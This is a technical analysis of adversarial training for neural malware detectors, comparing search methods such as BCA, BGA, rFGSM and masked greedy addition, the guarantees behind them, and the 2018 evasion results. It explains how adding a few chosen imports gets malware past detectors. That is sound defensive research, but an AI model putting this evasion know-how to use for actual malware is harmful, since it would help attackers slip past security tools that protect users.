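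Masked greedy addition skips $a$ because it is already present. It adds $b$, then $c$, and reaches $v = -0.9$. The 2016 version stops here because the malware evades the detector. The code's version continues, finds that adding $d$ would not help, and returns to the start, but it has saved $(1,1,1,0)$.

Both rounding methods also succeed. The derivatives of the loss with respect to $b$ and $c$ are positive at every step, so 50 steps of 0.02 take both features to 1, while $d$ stays at 0. Lowering $a$ during the search does no harm here because $v$ is linear.

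| Method | Version returned | $v$ | Probability of "malicious" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCA | (1,0,0,0) | 2.1 | 89% | malicious |
| BGA | (1,1,0,0) | 0.1 | 52% | malicious |
| Masked greedy addition | (1,1,1,0) | −0.9 | 29% | benign |
| dFGSM and rFGSM | (1,1,1,0) | −0.9 | 29% | benign |

A small change to the detector shows how the stall could mislead training. If the weight on $a$ is 1.9 instead of 3, adding $b$ has a slightly larger gain than removing $a$, so BCA adds $b$ and reaches $v = -1.0$, with a loss of 1.31. If the weight is 2.1, BCA stalls at the original malware, where $v = 1.2$ and the loss is 0.26. Raising the weight from 1.9 to 2.1 therefore reduces the loss that BCA finds by four fifths, but the true maximum, at $(1,1,1,0)$, falls only from 2.13 to 1.95, and adding $b$ alone would still evade the detector.

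Training can easily push the weight on $a$ above 2, because every feasible version of the malware contains $a$, so each training step on any of them raises that weight. The detector then looks much safer against BCA but is almost as easy to evade as before.

### Why BGA's stall is usually weaker

An original import can't block an addition in BGA as it does in BCA, because BGA flips every feature that passes the threshold. In the example, $a$ and $b$ passed together, and BGA made one useful addition. The original import can still hinder additions, because its large derivative increases the gradient's norm, which raises the threshold for all other features. If no absent feature reaches the threshold and no earlier addition is due for removal, the vector stops changing and BGA stalls too.

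This effect weakens as the number of features grows. One import with a derivative of size $D$ raises the threshold to at least $D/\sqrt{m}$, which is $D/2$ with four features and $D/151$ with 22,761. If the example had eleven more features that the detector ignored, the gradient would have the same length, but the threshold would fall from 1.89 to 0.97. BGA would then add $b$ and $c$ in one step, while BCA would still stall.

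So BGA's selectivity depends partly on how many irrelevant features the designer includes, and partly on absent features that BGA would never add. An absent import typical of malware has a negative gain, but its derivative still counts towards the norm. If thousands of such imports have large derivatives, moderately useful additions can fall below the threshold even when the original malware has no dominant import.

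Leaving the original features out of the norm would not always solve this. In the example, it would lower the threshold to 1.15, still above the gain of 1 for adding $c$. The norm would still include the derivative for $b$ after BGA has added $b$. If the norm covered only the features absent at each step, the threshold would fall to 0.56 after BGA added $b$, and BGA would add $c$ next.

### Evidence of the stall and a simple repair

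The 2018 results are consistent with the stall. Against a naturally trained detector, BCA had an evasion rate of 41.7 percent and masked greedy addition had one of 99.7 percent. Both methods had the same number of steps, and by the gradient identity both rank absent features in the same order, so the difference must come mainly from how they treat present features. BCA may have stalled, or it may have repeatedly added and removed the same import, and the mask prevents both. The published rates can't separate these two causes, but counting the steps in which the vector does not change would.

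Podschwadt and Takabi's test on 500 Android features is weaker evidence. BCA changed 1.26 features on average and BGA changed 1.14. Malware modified by BGA evaded the detector no more often than unmodified malware. Both averages are consistent with searches that stop after about one addition, but they might also be this low because few additions help malware evade the detector.

BCA needs only a small repair. Its argmax should skip the original features but still consider the search's own additions:

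$$j^* \in \arg\max_{i:\,x_i=0}\,(1-2x_i^{t})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{t}}.$$

The condition $x_i = 0$ refers to the original malware, so this version can't select an original import. Unlike masked greedy addition, it can undo a single addition that has become harmful. In the four-feature example, it adds $b$ and then $c$ and returns the best feasible version.

Verwer and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2018 paper, put such a mask into their multi-bit search, GRAMS. They observe that following the plain gradient can turn ones into zeros, which breaks the addition-only rule, so they set the gradient to zero wherever the original malware has a feature. Their stated objection to BCA, however, is that flipping one bit at a time improves the loss only slowly when there are many features. The repair would not change that, because 49 flips are too few for a search that needs hundreds.

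Results are also harder to compare because descriptions of the two methods vary. The main text of the 2018 paper describes BGA as setting bits, but the formal definition also allows it to clear them. Li and colleagues describe both BGA and BCA as changing features only from 0 to 1. An implementation that follows their description and considers only absent features would not have BCA's stall, so its results, though labeled BCA, would be little guide to how the version that Al-Dujaili and colleagues released performs.

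## What mathematics guarantees about an approximate worst case

None of the four methods always finds the worst feasible version of a malware sample. How close they come depends on the detector, and for simple detectors we can work this out with a short calculation.

### Linear detectors

A linear detector adds up the weights of the features that a program has. With $v$ again as the lead of the "malicious" score over the "benign" one,

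$$v(x) = c + \sum_j w_j x_j.$$

A feature with a negative weight makes a program look more benign, by the same amount whatever else the program contains. The attacker can therefore decide about each feature separately. The worst case adds every absent feature with a negative weight, which gives

$$\min_{\bar{x}\in S(x)} v(\bar{x}) = v(x) + \sum_{j:\,x_j=0}\min(0,w_j).$$

The rounding methods find this version if they take enough steps, because the derivative of the loss, $-p_0w_j$, never changes sign during the search. dFGSM needs $k\varepsilon$ to exceed 0.5, and rFGSM is certain to succeed once $k\varepsilon$ reaches 1.

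Masked greedy addition finds the same version but needs one step per feature. It adds the most useful features first, so after 20 steps it has the best possible attack with 20 additions. BCA adds the same features in the same order unless an original feature stalls it. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, ran such an attack on Android detectors. Against linear models, the attack ranks pieces of benign code by how far their weights lower the malware score and adds them in that order. With at most 100 pieces per app, it evaded a standard linear detector on every app the detector had previously caught.

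BGA can miss the worst case no matter how many steps it takes. A linear detector's gradient has the same proportions everywhere, so a feature that doesn't meet BGA's threshold at the first step never meets it. In the earlier example of 22,661 absent imports whose derivatives follow a bell curve, the worst case adds about 11,300 imports. BGA adds about 3,600 of them and achieves 61 percent of the possible reduction in $v$. Masked greedy addition, with 49 additions, achieves less than 2 percent, although that may be enough to evade the detector.

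### Two features that work only together

Neural networks can respond to combinations of features, and this can defeat all of these searches. Consider an invented detector with two features, $a$ and $b$, and malware that has neither:

$$v = 1 + 0.10a + 0.12b - 3\max(0,\ a+b-1).$$

The last term needs only one hidden rectified linear unit (ReLU), the type of neuron used in the 2018 detector. The term has no effect until both features are present.

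| Version $(a,b)$ | $v$ | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the original | 1.00 | 0.31 | malicious |
| (1,0) | 1.10 | 0.29 | malicious |
| (0,1) | 1.12 | 0.28 | malicious |
| (1,1) | −1.78 | 1.94 | benign |

Adding either feature alone makes the program look slightly more malicious, but adding both easily evades the detector. At the original program, the derivatives of the loss with respect to both features are negative. The rounding methods therefore step both features downward, and clipping keeps them at 0. BGA flips neither feature because neither has a positive gain.

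BCA has to flip a feature, so it adds $a$, which does the least harm. At (1,0) the bracket is exactly 0, and neural network software normally sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 there. The best flip then appears to be removing $a$, so BCA alternates between the versions with and without $a$ until its steps run out. The code's masked greedy addition does the same. All of these methods return the original malware.

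Better gradients would not help, because even a search that computed the true loss after each individual flip would find that both flips lower it. A search can find the attack only if it tries two flips together or starts from a different point.

The 2018 definition allows a search to start at any feasible vector, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues left the effect of the starting point for later work. The random start in ALFA-group's code, which is off by default, would pick each of the four versions with equal probability. Only a start at (1,1) gives the answer, because every method still returns the original from the other three versions. One random start succeeds 25 percent of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 94 percent of the time.

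A random start is much less likely to include all the features of a larger combination. If ten features had to be present together, it would include all of them once in 1,024 tries on average. At full scale, a random start can also add thousands of imports that make the program look more malicious, far more than BCA can remove in the steps it has.

### Danskin's theorem

Each training step lowers the loss on one version of the malware, but as the weights change, a different version may become the worst. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which a training step can ignore this. Write the worst-case loss as

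$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\bar{x}\in S(x)} L(\theta,\bar{x},1).$$

If a single version $x^*$ attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,x^*,1).$$

In other words, training can treat the worst version as if it were an ordinary, fixed example.

Suppose the set of versions is finite, and one version has a loss of 1.94 while every other version has a loss of at most 1.90. The losses change continuously with the weights, so after a small enough change in the weights, the first version still has the highest loss. For such small changes, the worst-case loss equals the loss on that version, so the two have the same gradient.

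The theorem does not require continuous inputs. According to *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), it requires a non-empty, compact set of inputs and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights is continuous. $S(x)$ meets the first condition because it always contains the original malware and is finite, and every finite set is compact. The second condition can fail for a ReLU network when a neuron's input is exactly 0. Al-Dujaili and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the fact that training on images works well anyway.

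A more serious problem arises when several versions share the highest loss, because a step that lowers the loss of one may raise the loss of another. Moving against the gradient at one of these maximizers therefore may not lower the worst-case loss, contrary to what Mądry and colleagues concluded and Al-Dujaili and colleagues repeat. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a 2023 correction that makes this point.

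For example, suppose two versions tie for the highest loss, and their loss gradients with respect to two weights are $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$. A small step against the first gradient lowers the first loss but raises the second twice as fast, so the worst-case loss rises. A step in the direction $(-1,-3)$ would lower both. The 2023 correction includes an algorithm that looks for such directions by combining the gradients from several adversarial examples. The malware methods return only one version per sample, so there is no second gradient to combine with the first. Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties can have the same effect because training steps have finite size.

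### Training on a lower bound

Danskin's theorem also assumes that the search finds a true maximizer. All four methods compare their result with the original malware, so the version $\hat{x}$ that they return satisfies

$$L(\theta,x,1)\ \le\ L(\theta,\hat{x},1)\ \le\ \max_{\bar{x}\in S(x)}L(\theta,\bar{x},1).$$

Training lowers the middle quantity, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

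In the two-feature example, the lower bound is 0.31 and the worst case is 1.94. Training on (0,0), the version that the search returns, can only raise the constant, because the hidden neuron is inactive there and its weights receive no gradient. If the constant rises from 1 to 2.25, the training loss falls to 0.10. But adding both features still gives $v = -0.53$, so the malware still evades the detector.

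*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but that adversarial training generally works against the type of change used in training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) is more cautious. It warns that the gradient can mislead training if the search result is far from optimal, and notes that people often stop the search early.

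Mądry and colleagues partly defend using a local maximum by noting that it is the true maximum of some smaller set, to which the theorem applies. For bit flips, that set can be the versions the search has evaluated. With $k = 50$, BGA and BCA return the worst of at most 50 versions, and the rounding methods return the worse of two. A small training step then lowers the highest loss among those versions, barring ties. It may not lower the loss elsewhere in the feasible set, and the next search may visit different versions.

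Li and colleagues changed the problem in *PAD* to try to get a stronger guarantee. They learn a convex function that measures how far a program lies from ordinary programs, and the attack has to keep this measure low while evading the detector. A convex penalty can remove misleading local peaks in the relaxed problem, but rounding the solution back to binary features can still undo the search's gains.

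### When greedy search has a guarantee

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding the best discrete attack is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target.

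A very small ReLU detector can encode this problem. Give each absent feature a whole number $s_j$, choose a target $T$, and let

$$v = \left|\sum_j s_jx_j - T\right| - 0.5.$$

Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute difference between $T$ and the sum of the added features' numbers. The malware evades this detector only if that difference is zero. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and $T$ is 11, the attacker must add the first and third features. With thousands of large numbers, finding the right combination may be infeasible.

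Greedy search does have a guarantee if the benefits of additions diminish. Let $F(A)$ be the attacker's objective after adding the features in set $A$. The function is submodular if adding feature $j$ to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

$$F(A\cup\{j\})-F(A)\ \ge\ F(B\cup\{j\})-F(B) \quad\text{for } A\subseteq B.$$

If adding a feature also never lowers $F$, greedy search achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible gain for the same number of additions. This guarantee applies to a search that measures the true gain of every candidate. A search that estimates gains from a gradient, as masked greedy addition does, may choose worse features.

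Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified text classifiers. The first is a convolutional network with no softmax layer, non-overlapping windows and no negative output weights. For this network, the proof also requires that every allowed word replacement raise every filter's response. The second is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights and a concave activation function, which rules out ReLU. Neither result covers an ordinary feed-forward ReLU detector.

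The two-feature example shows that such a detector can violate the condition. Adding $b$ to the original lowers the loss by 0.03, but adding it after $a$ raises the loss by 1.65, so the benefit grows instead of diminishing. Lei and colleagues define $F(A)$ as the best result from any subset of $A$, so adding an option never lowers $F$. With this definition, each feature alone gains nothing and both together gain 1.62, so the function is still not submodular.

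*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) uses a looser condition, weak submodularity, which allows some interaction between features. Its guarantee depends on how much of a set's joint gain its members achieve individually. In the example they achieve none of it, so this condition gives no guarantee either.

A search can handle interactions among a few features by testing combinations of changes. Lei and colleagues use the gradient to pick the five most influential words, then try all combinations of replacements for them. When they could replace up to 20 percent of the words in news articles, this method fooled a convolutional classifier 45.4 percent of the time. Replacing one word at a time by its measured effect succeeded 28.4 percent of the time, and a purely gradient-based method succeeded 12.8 percent of the time. Part of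 the advantage came from random noise in the classifier, which obscured the effect of single replacements. Five indicator features have only 32 combinations, and testing them all would solve the two-feature example in one step.

### Exact searches and upper bounds

Exact inner maximization is possible for small ReLU networks. A ReLU network is linear except where its neurons switch between active and inactive. A mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent both the features and these switches, and solving it gives the true maximum. But the solving time can grow exponentially, and the 2018 detector has 22,761 features and 900 hidden neurons. Solving such a program for each of the 1.7 million searches in training would be impractical.

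Certified training avoids the exact search by computing an upper bound on the worst-case loss. One way to compute this bound is to track the range of possible values through the network. In the two-feature example, $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, so the hidden neuron's output also lies between 0 and 1. Therefore $v$ cannot fall below $1 - 3 = -2$, and the loss cannot exceed 2.13, compared with a true maximum of 1.94. Training that pushed the upper bound below 0.69 would rule out evasion.

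These bounds can be very loose. This calculation treats $a$ and $b$ as absent where they would raise $v$ but present where they lower it. In a large network, thousands of absent features can create such contradictions in hundreds of neurons, and the bound may be far from the real worst case.

Existing certificates often cover only limited changes. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) trains detectors to satisfy robustness properties for insertions and deletions, since attackers can often delete content easily. Attackers then need to make more changes to evade detection, but they can still succeed. Gimenez and colleagues point out that certificates from randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input, hold only for small changes, while malware can change a great deal and still work.

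### Monotone detectors

The inner maximization becomes trivial if adding a feature can never lower $v$. In such a monotone detector, the worst feasible version is the original malware:

$$\max_{\bar{x}\in S(x)}L(\theta,\bar{x},1) = L(\theta,x,1).$$

Natural and min-max training are then identical, and no search is necessary. A linear detector or ReLU network is monotone if none of its weights is negative. Constraining only the last layer of a ReLU network is not enough. Herzog and colleagues found that an attack still evaded such a network every time.

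Gimenez and colleagues proved that a monotone detector is robust if the attacker can only raise feature values. They also proved a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one that uses suitably transformed features.

Robustness of this kind can cause false positives that no training method can avoid. If a benign program has the vector $[1,1,0]$, a detector that catches every feasible version of malware $[1,0,0]$ must also flag the benign program. Herzog and colleagues report that this overlap affects 32 percent of Android malware when the detector uses 10,000 features, 14 percent with 100,000 and 3 percent with all features.

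In practice, monotone models also lose accuracy because they can't count benign features as evidence that a program is benign. Gimenez and colleagues measured this loss on Windows programs, using 40 features they chose because attackers find them hard to reduce. They used ROC AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malware sample above a random benign program, so guessing scores 50 percent. Herzog and colleagues tested Android detectors on 30 months of new apps, with monthly updates. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

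| Model | Features | Measure | Unconstrained | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 40, Windows | ROC AUC | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Neural network | 40, Windows | ROC AUC | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| Linear | 10,000, Android | F1 | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 10,000, Android | F1 | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network | 10,000, Android | F1 | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | all, Android | F1 | 48.1% | 38.4% |

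No attack evaded any of the monotone models in the table. MalSets, the design of Herzog and colleagues, loses about a fifth of its F1 score but still slightly outperforms the unconstrained neural network. MalSets turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, processes each list separately, and keeps the largest value in each position across the lists. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but never lower them, so only the final layer needs non-negative weights.

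The guarantee fails when an attacker can lower a feature. Gimenez and colleagues also tested monotone models on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features for Windows programs. Some of these features are proportions, such as each byte value's share of the readable text, and an attacker can lower them by adding other text. Monotone trees had a ROC AUC of 92.7 percent on EMBER, but at least one of eight attacks evaded them on 26.5 percent of the malware samples.

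Their own method, ERDALT, learns from example attacks how to combine features so that the attacker's changes cannot lower the combined values, then feeds those values to a monotone network. It reached a ROC AUC of 93.0 percent on EMBER, slightly above the 91.6 percent of an ordinary neural network. Attacks still evaded it on 4 percent of samples, because its guarantee holds only if training covers every kind of change an attacker can make.

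## The 2018 controlled comparison on Windows programs

Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared the searches by experiment because it isn't possible to determine mathematically which one produces the most robust detector for a ReLU network of realistic size. They trained six networks that differed only in how the malware was treated during training, then attacked each network with every method.

### Six networks under the same conditions

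Al-Dujaili and colleagues took their malware from VirusShare, a public malware collection, and their benign programs from download sites. They used 19,000 files of each kind from this corpus, each with 22,761 import features. They trained on 60 percent of the files, validated on 20 percent and tested on the remaining 3,800 malicious and 3,800 benign files. All six networks have three hidden layers of 300 neurons, and every search used $k = 50$. One network trained on unmodified malware, four trained with dFGSM, rFGSM, BGA and BCA respectively, and one trained with masked greedy addition.

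The ALFA-group code gives every run the same random seed, so all six networks use the same split of the files and start from the same weights, and none of them gets a luckier split or starting point than the others.

After training, each attack ran a new search against the finished network using that network's own gradients, as an attacker with a copy of the detector could. The evasion rate is the share of all 3,800 malware samples that the network labels benign after the attack, including those it missed before any modification. An attack never returns a version with a lower loss than the original, so samples the network already missed stay missed. The evasion rate therefore can't fall below the miss rate on unmodified malware, and the attack's effect is the difference between the two.

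### The evasion rates

Each row of the table is a trained network, and each column is an attack. All figures are percentages of the malware test samples.

| Trained with | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Masked greedy addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
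| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |
| Masked greedy addition | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 |

The naturally trained detector, which has no hardening, is nearly useless against an attacker who has a copy of it. Four of the five attacks get all but about 11 of the 3,800 samples past it. BCA gets only 41.7 percent past, probably because it often stalls on imports that the malware already has.

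BCA is a weak attack, so a low BCA evasion rate is poor evidence that a network is robust. Against the dFGSM-trained network, BCA evades detection 27.4 percent of the time and masked greedy addition 99.2 percent, although both can make at most 49 changes. BCA is also a poor training method. Training with it lowers BCA's evasion rate from 41.7 to 7.9 percent, but dFGSM and rFGSM still succeed 99.5 percent of the time, masked greedy addition 98.6 percent and BGA 91.8 percent.

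Evasion rates vary most across attacks for the dFGSM-trained network. It misses 6.4 percent of the malware with or without the dFGSM attack, and BGA raises that rate by less than one percentage point. Masked greedy addition, however, succeeds almost as often as it does against the naturally trained network. BGA training gives partial protection, with an evasion rate of 68.4 percent under masked greedy addition and 39.6 percent under dFGSM.

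The rFGSM-trained network performs best overall. None of the four maximizers evades it more than 7.0 percent of the time, but masked greedy addition does so 35.0 percent of the time. Al-Dujaili and colleagues conclude that rFGSM is their most successful training method, because every other network does badly against at least one attack. Still, getting more than a third of malware past the detector is a good result for an attacker, and this attack added at most 49 imports to each program.

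### Many additions and few additions

Masked greedy addition changes a few well-chosen features, while the rounding methods and BGA can add thousands. Networks trained on large additions do worst against masked greedy addition. The network trained with masked greedy addition is evaded by that attack 15.6 percent of the time, but by the rounding methods 69.3 percent of the time.

A plausible explanation is that each network learns to recognize the kind of modification used in its training. If most modified malware has thousands of extra imports, the network can learn that a very long import list is suspicious. That rule would catch dFGSM's versions but miss a program with 30 extra imports. A network trained only on short additions has no examples from which to learn that rule. rFGSM may do better because its random thresholds can produce many different subsets of the same additions. The experiment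 can't confirm these explanations because the released code doesn't count how many features each attack adds.

Rare imports may also matter. The list of 22,761 features comes from the whole corpus of 54,691 files, but the networks trained on only 22,800 of them. If no training program has an import, its entry is always 0 and natural training never changes its weights. Those weights keep their random starting values, so about half of such imports would make a program look more benign by chance. An attack that adds thousands of imports can use all of the ones that do. Min-max training with that attack adds the same imports to the training malware and corrects their weights. BCA adds few imports and would leave most of these weights unchanged, which is consistent with its poor results in the table.

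The results support the earlier point that dFGSM and rFGSM can differ only on features whose derivatives change sign or vanish during the search. The two attacks have identical evasion rates against the networks trained naturally, with BCA and with masked greedy addition, but different rates against the three networks trained on large additions. The gap is widest against the BGA-trained network, where dFGSM succeeds 39.6 percent of the time and rFGSM 17.8 percent. Against the dFGSM-trained network, rFGSM succeeds 21.1 percent of the time and dFGSM does not increase evasion. Gradients seem to be less steady in networks hardened this way than in undefended detectors like those that Podschwadt and Takabi attacked.

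### Mean and worst-case evasion

The networks' ranking depends on how one summarizes each row. The next table gives each network's mean evasion rate over the five attacks, that mean excluding the attack used in its training, and its highest rate under any single attack.

| Trained with | Mean, five attacks | Mean without own attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| rFGSM | 12.1 | 13.7 | 35.0 |
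| BGA | 28.9 | 34.2 | 68.4 |
| dFGSM | 32.3 | 38.8 | 99.2 |
| Masked greedy addition | 41.2 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| BCA | 79.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Natural training | 88.1 | – | 99.7 |

dFGSM training beats masked greedy addition by nine points on the mean across attacks, but it loses by 30 points on the worst attack, where it is hardly better than natural training.

The worst case is a better measure than the mean because an attacker can choose the method. The mean also depends on which attacks are included. Three of the five can add many features, so the mean favors networks that resist large additions. Without rFGSM, which often behaves like dFGSM, the mean would be 35.1 percent for dFGSM training and 34.1 percent for masked greedy addition, reversing their order.

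A detector's error rate under the strongest single attack can understate its risk of evasion. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends trying every attack on each sample and counting the sample as evaded if any attack succeeds. In Goodfellow's example, two attacks each fool a detector on a different half of the samples, so either attack alone gives an error rate of 50 percent, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds.

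Al-Dujaili and colleagues do not publish results for individual samples, but their table limits what this combined attack could achieve. The rFGSM-trained network misses 5.7 percent of unmodified malware. Beyond these samples, dFGSM gains 1.3 points, rFGSM and BGA 0.2 points each, BCA 1.1 and masked greedy addition 29.3. If no two attacks succeeded on the same additional sample, the total would be

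$$5.7 + 1.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.1 + 29.3 = 37.8.$$

The rFGSM-trained network's combined evasion rate therefore lies between 35.0 and about 38 percent. Every other network has a rate of at least 68.4 percent under one attack alone, so the rFGSM-trained network has the lowest combined rate of the six however the attacks overlap.

Second place is much less certain. The networks trained with BGA and with masked greedy addition could each have a combined rate anywhere from just under 70 percent to 100 percent. Their order also depends on the denominator. If the rate covers only malware that the network caught before the attack, the worst case is 65.8 percent for BGA training and 64.3 percent for masked greedy addition, so BGA training falls behind masked greedy addition.

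### Accuracy, false alarms and missed malware

All six networks classify between 90.8 and 92.1 percent of unmodified test files correctly. They differ in how their errors divide between false positives (benign programs labeled malicious) and false negatives (malware labeled benign).

| Trained with | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural training | 91.9% | 8.2% | 8.1% |
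| dFGSM | 92.0% | 9.6% | 6.4% |
| rFGSM | 91.3% | 11.8% | 5.7% |
| BGA | 92.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| BCA | 91.6% | 9.1% | 7.6% |
| Masked greedy addition | 90.8% | 4.3% | 14.0% |

Compared with the naturally trained detector, the rFGSM-trained detector raises about 137 more false alarms on the 3,800 benign files and misses about 91 fewer of the 3,800 malicious ones. The detector trained with masked greedy addition raises half as many false alarms as the naturally trained one but misses far more malware.

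Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the extra false positives to the modified malware. Adding imports can make malware resemble benign programs, so a network that learns to flag the modified versions may also flag real benign programs near them. They say the modified versions also reduce false negatives, by making the network more confident about vectors where the original data had few malicious examples. This explanation is reasonable for the rFGSM figures but fits BGA less well, because BGA training leaves the false positive rate unchanged even though BGA can also add thousands of imports.

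They attribute the opposite effect of masked greedy addition to its different objective, but the softmax rules out that explanation, as shown earlier. Training may instead have shifted the network's overall balance towards "benign". This would both reduce false alarms and increase misses, as would raising the probability that a detector needs before it reports malware.

Each network labels a program malicious if its probability exceeds one half, and at this threshold the networks have very different false positive rates. This affects the comparison of robustness because a detector that flags more programs will usually catch more modified malware too. The rFGSM-trained network has the lowest worst-case evasion rate, 35.0 percent, but also the highest false positive rate, 11.8 percent. The network trained with masked greedy addition has a worst-case evasion rate of 69.3 percent and the lowest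 false positive rate, 4.3 percent. Some of the gap in evasion may arise because the rFGSM-trained network flags programs more readily. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold so that all six had the same false positive rate, and repeat the attacks.

The false positive rates are also high for practical use. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) warn in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that test sets with inflated shares of malware make detectors look more useful than they are. The 2018 test set is half malware. If only 100 out of 10,000 programs were malicious, the naturally trained network would catch 92 of them and raise 812 false alarms, about nine per detection. The rFGSM-trained network would catch 94 and raise 1,168, about twelve per detection.

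According to *EMBER2024* (2025), a benchmark with more than 3.2 million files, many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. Its basic classifier, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, catches 94.5 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent. This result gives an idea of the standard, but it isn't directly comparable with those of the 2018 networks because the data and features differ. If Al-Dujaili and colleagues had raised their thresholds to reach a false positive rate of 1 percent, every network would have missed more malware, and the same modified programs would have evaded detection at least as often.

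### Sampling error and random seeds

With $n$ test samples and an evasion rate $p$, the standard error from the choice of samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.35$ and $n = 3{,}800$, the standard error is 0.8 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 33.5 to 36.5 percent. The large gaps in the evasion table are far too wide to be sampling error, but sampling error could easily explain the gap between BGA training and masked greedy addition in the worst case (68.4 against 69.3 percent). With rFGSM training, false positives rise and false negatives fall by more than four standard errors each. The 0.9-point rise in false positives with BCA could easily be chance.

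These intervals describe how the same six networks would do on other test files from the same source. They leave out the variation between training runs, which may be larger. Al-Dujaili and colleagues report one network per method, and the released code trains each with seed 1. Sharing a seed removes one difference between the methods, but another seed might still give a different ranking. Networks trained against different attacks soon diverge, even from the same seed, and some may turn out well by luck.

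Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured this kind of variation for image classifiers. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits with different seeds and stopped each at nearly the same accuracy. For each of 100 test images, they tried to prove that no small change of a given size could alter the network's answer. The standard deviation across networks was 0.057 points for accuracy and up to 28.9 points for the share of images with a proof. When the task was to recognize frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation of that share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the size of the change.

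If evasion rates varied as much as the digit results, the difference between two single runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of about 41 points, and rFGSM's 33-point lead over BGA training in the worst case would be weak evidence. If the standard deviation were 5 points per run, the lead would be convincing. One run per method is not enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. Le and Cao's numbers don't apply directly, because the digit networks had no adversarial training and their robustness was measured with proofs instead of attacks. But the numbers show that six detectors with nearly equal accuracy could still differ widely in robustness because of the seed alone.

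Some of the 2018 findings are less likely than others to be due to chance. The BCA-trained network fails against four different attacks, and BCA has a known defect that would cause this. The ranking of rFGSM, BGA and masked greedy addition is less certain because it is based on intermediate rates, which can vary more between runs.

### Selecting each network with its own attack

The code chooses each network's final weights using a validation loss that depends partly on an attack, and the experiment script sets this attack to the one used in training. For example, the code chooses the dFGSM-trained network's weights partly by their resistance to dFGSM.

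Selecting by performance under attack is sensible in itself. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that robustness on test data does not improve steadily during adversarial training, so the stopping point matters. For a classifier of small photographs, choosing the stopping point by attacking separate validation images gave an error rate under attack of 46.9 percent, compared with 46.7 percent at the best stopping point in hindsight.

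The malware experiment uses a different selection test for each network, which favors the diagonal of the evasion table, where the training method and the attack match. A network's own attack raises the evasion rate by only 0 to 1.6 points over the rate for unmodified malware, but much of this resistance would probably appear without the selection rule, because each network trains on that attack. Using the same test for every network would remove the bias. For example, the code could run all five attacks on each validation sample and use the highest loss.

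Leaving out the attack each network was trained against does not change the order of the five hardened networks by mean evasion rate, but it removes most of the apparent benefit of BCA training. Over all five attacks, the mean evasion rate is 79.5 percent with BCA training and 88.1 percent with natural training. Over the four attacks other than BCA, the rates are 97.4 and 99.7 percent.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues treat the low diagonal as confirmation of the min-max formulation. They contrast it with masked greedy addition, whose network resists BCA slightly better than the attack it was trained on (14.1 against 15.6 percent), and attribute this to the method's different objective. A simpler explanation is that masked greedy addition, which doesn't stall, is the stronger attack and should succeed somewhat more often even against a network trained on it.

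### Limits of the attacks

The 35.0 percent for rFGSM training is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and the attack that produced it may have stopped too soon. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether an attack succeeds more often. With $k = 100$, masked greedy addition could add up to 99 imports instead of 49, and more samples might evade the network. The paper also recommends starting an iterative attack from random points at least once, and cites evidence that ten such points are effective. All attacks in the 2018 experiment started at the original malware.

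The same paper recommends plotting the success rate against the perturbation budget. For malware, the plot would show how many samples evade each network after 1, 5, 10 or 50 added imports. The evasion table doesn't show this, so it compares attacks that may have made very different numbers of changes. Two networks can have the same evasion rate even if an attacker usually needs two additions to evade one and 40 to evade the other. The evasion rates of 99.2 percent for dFGSM training and 99.7 percent for natural training could hide such a difference.

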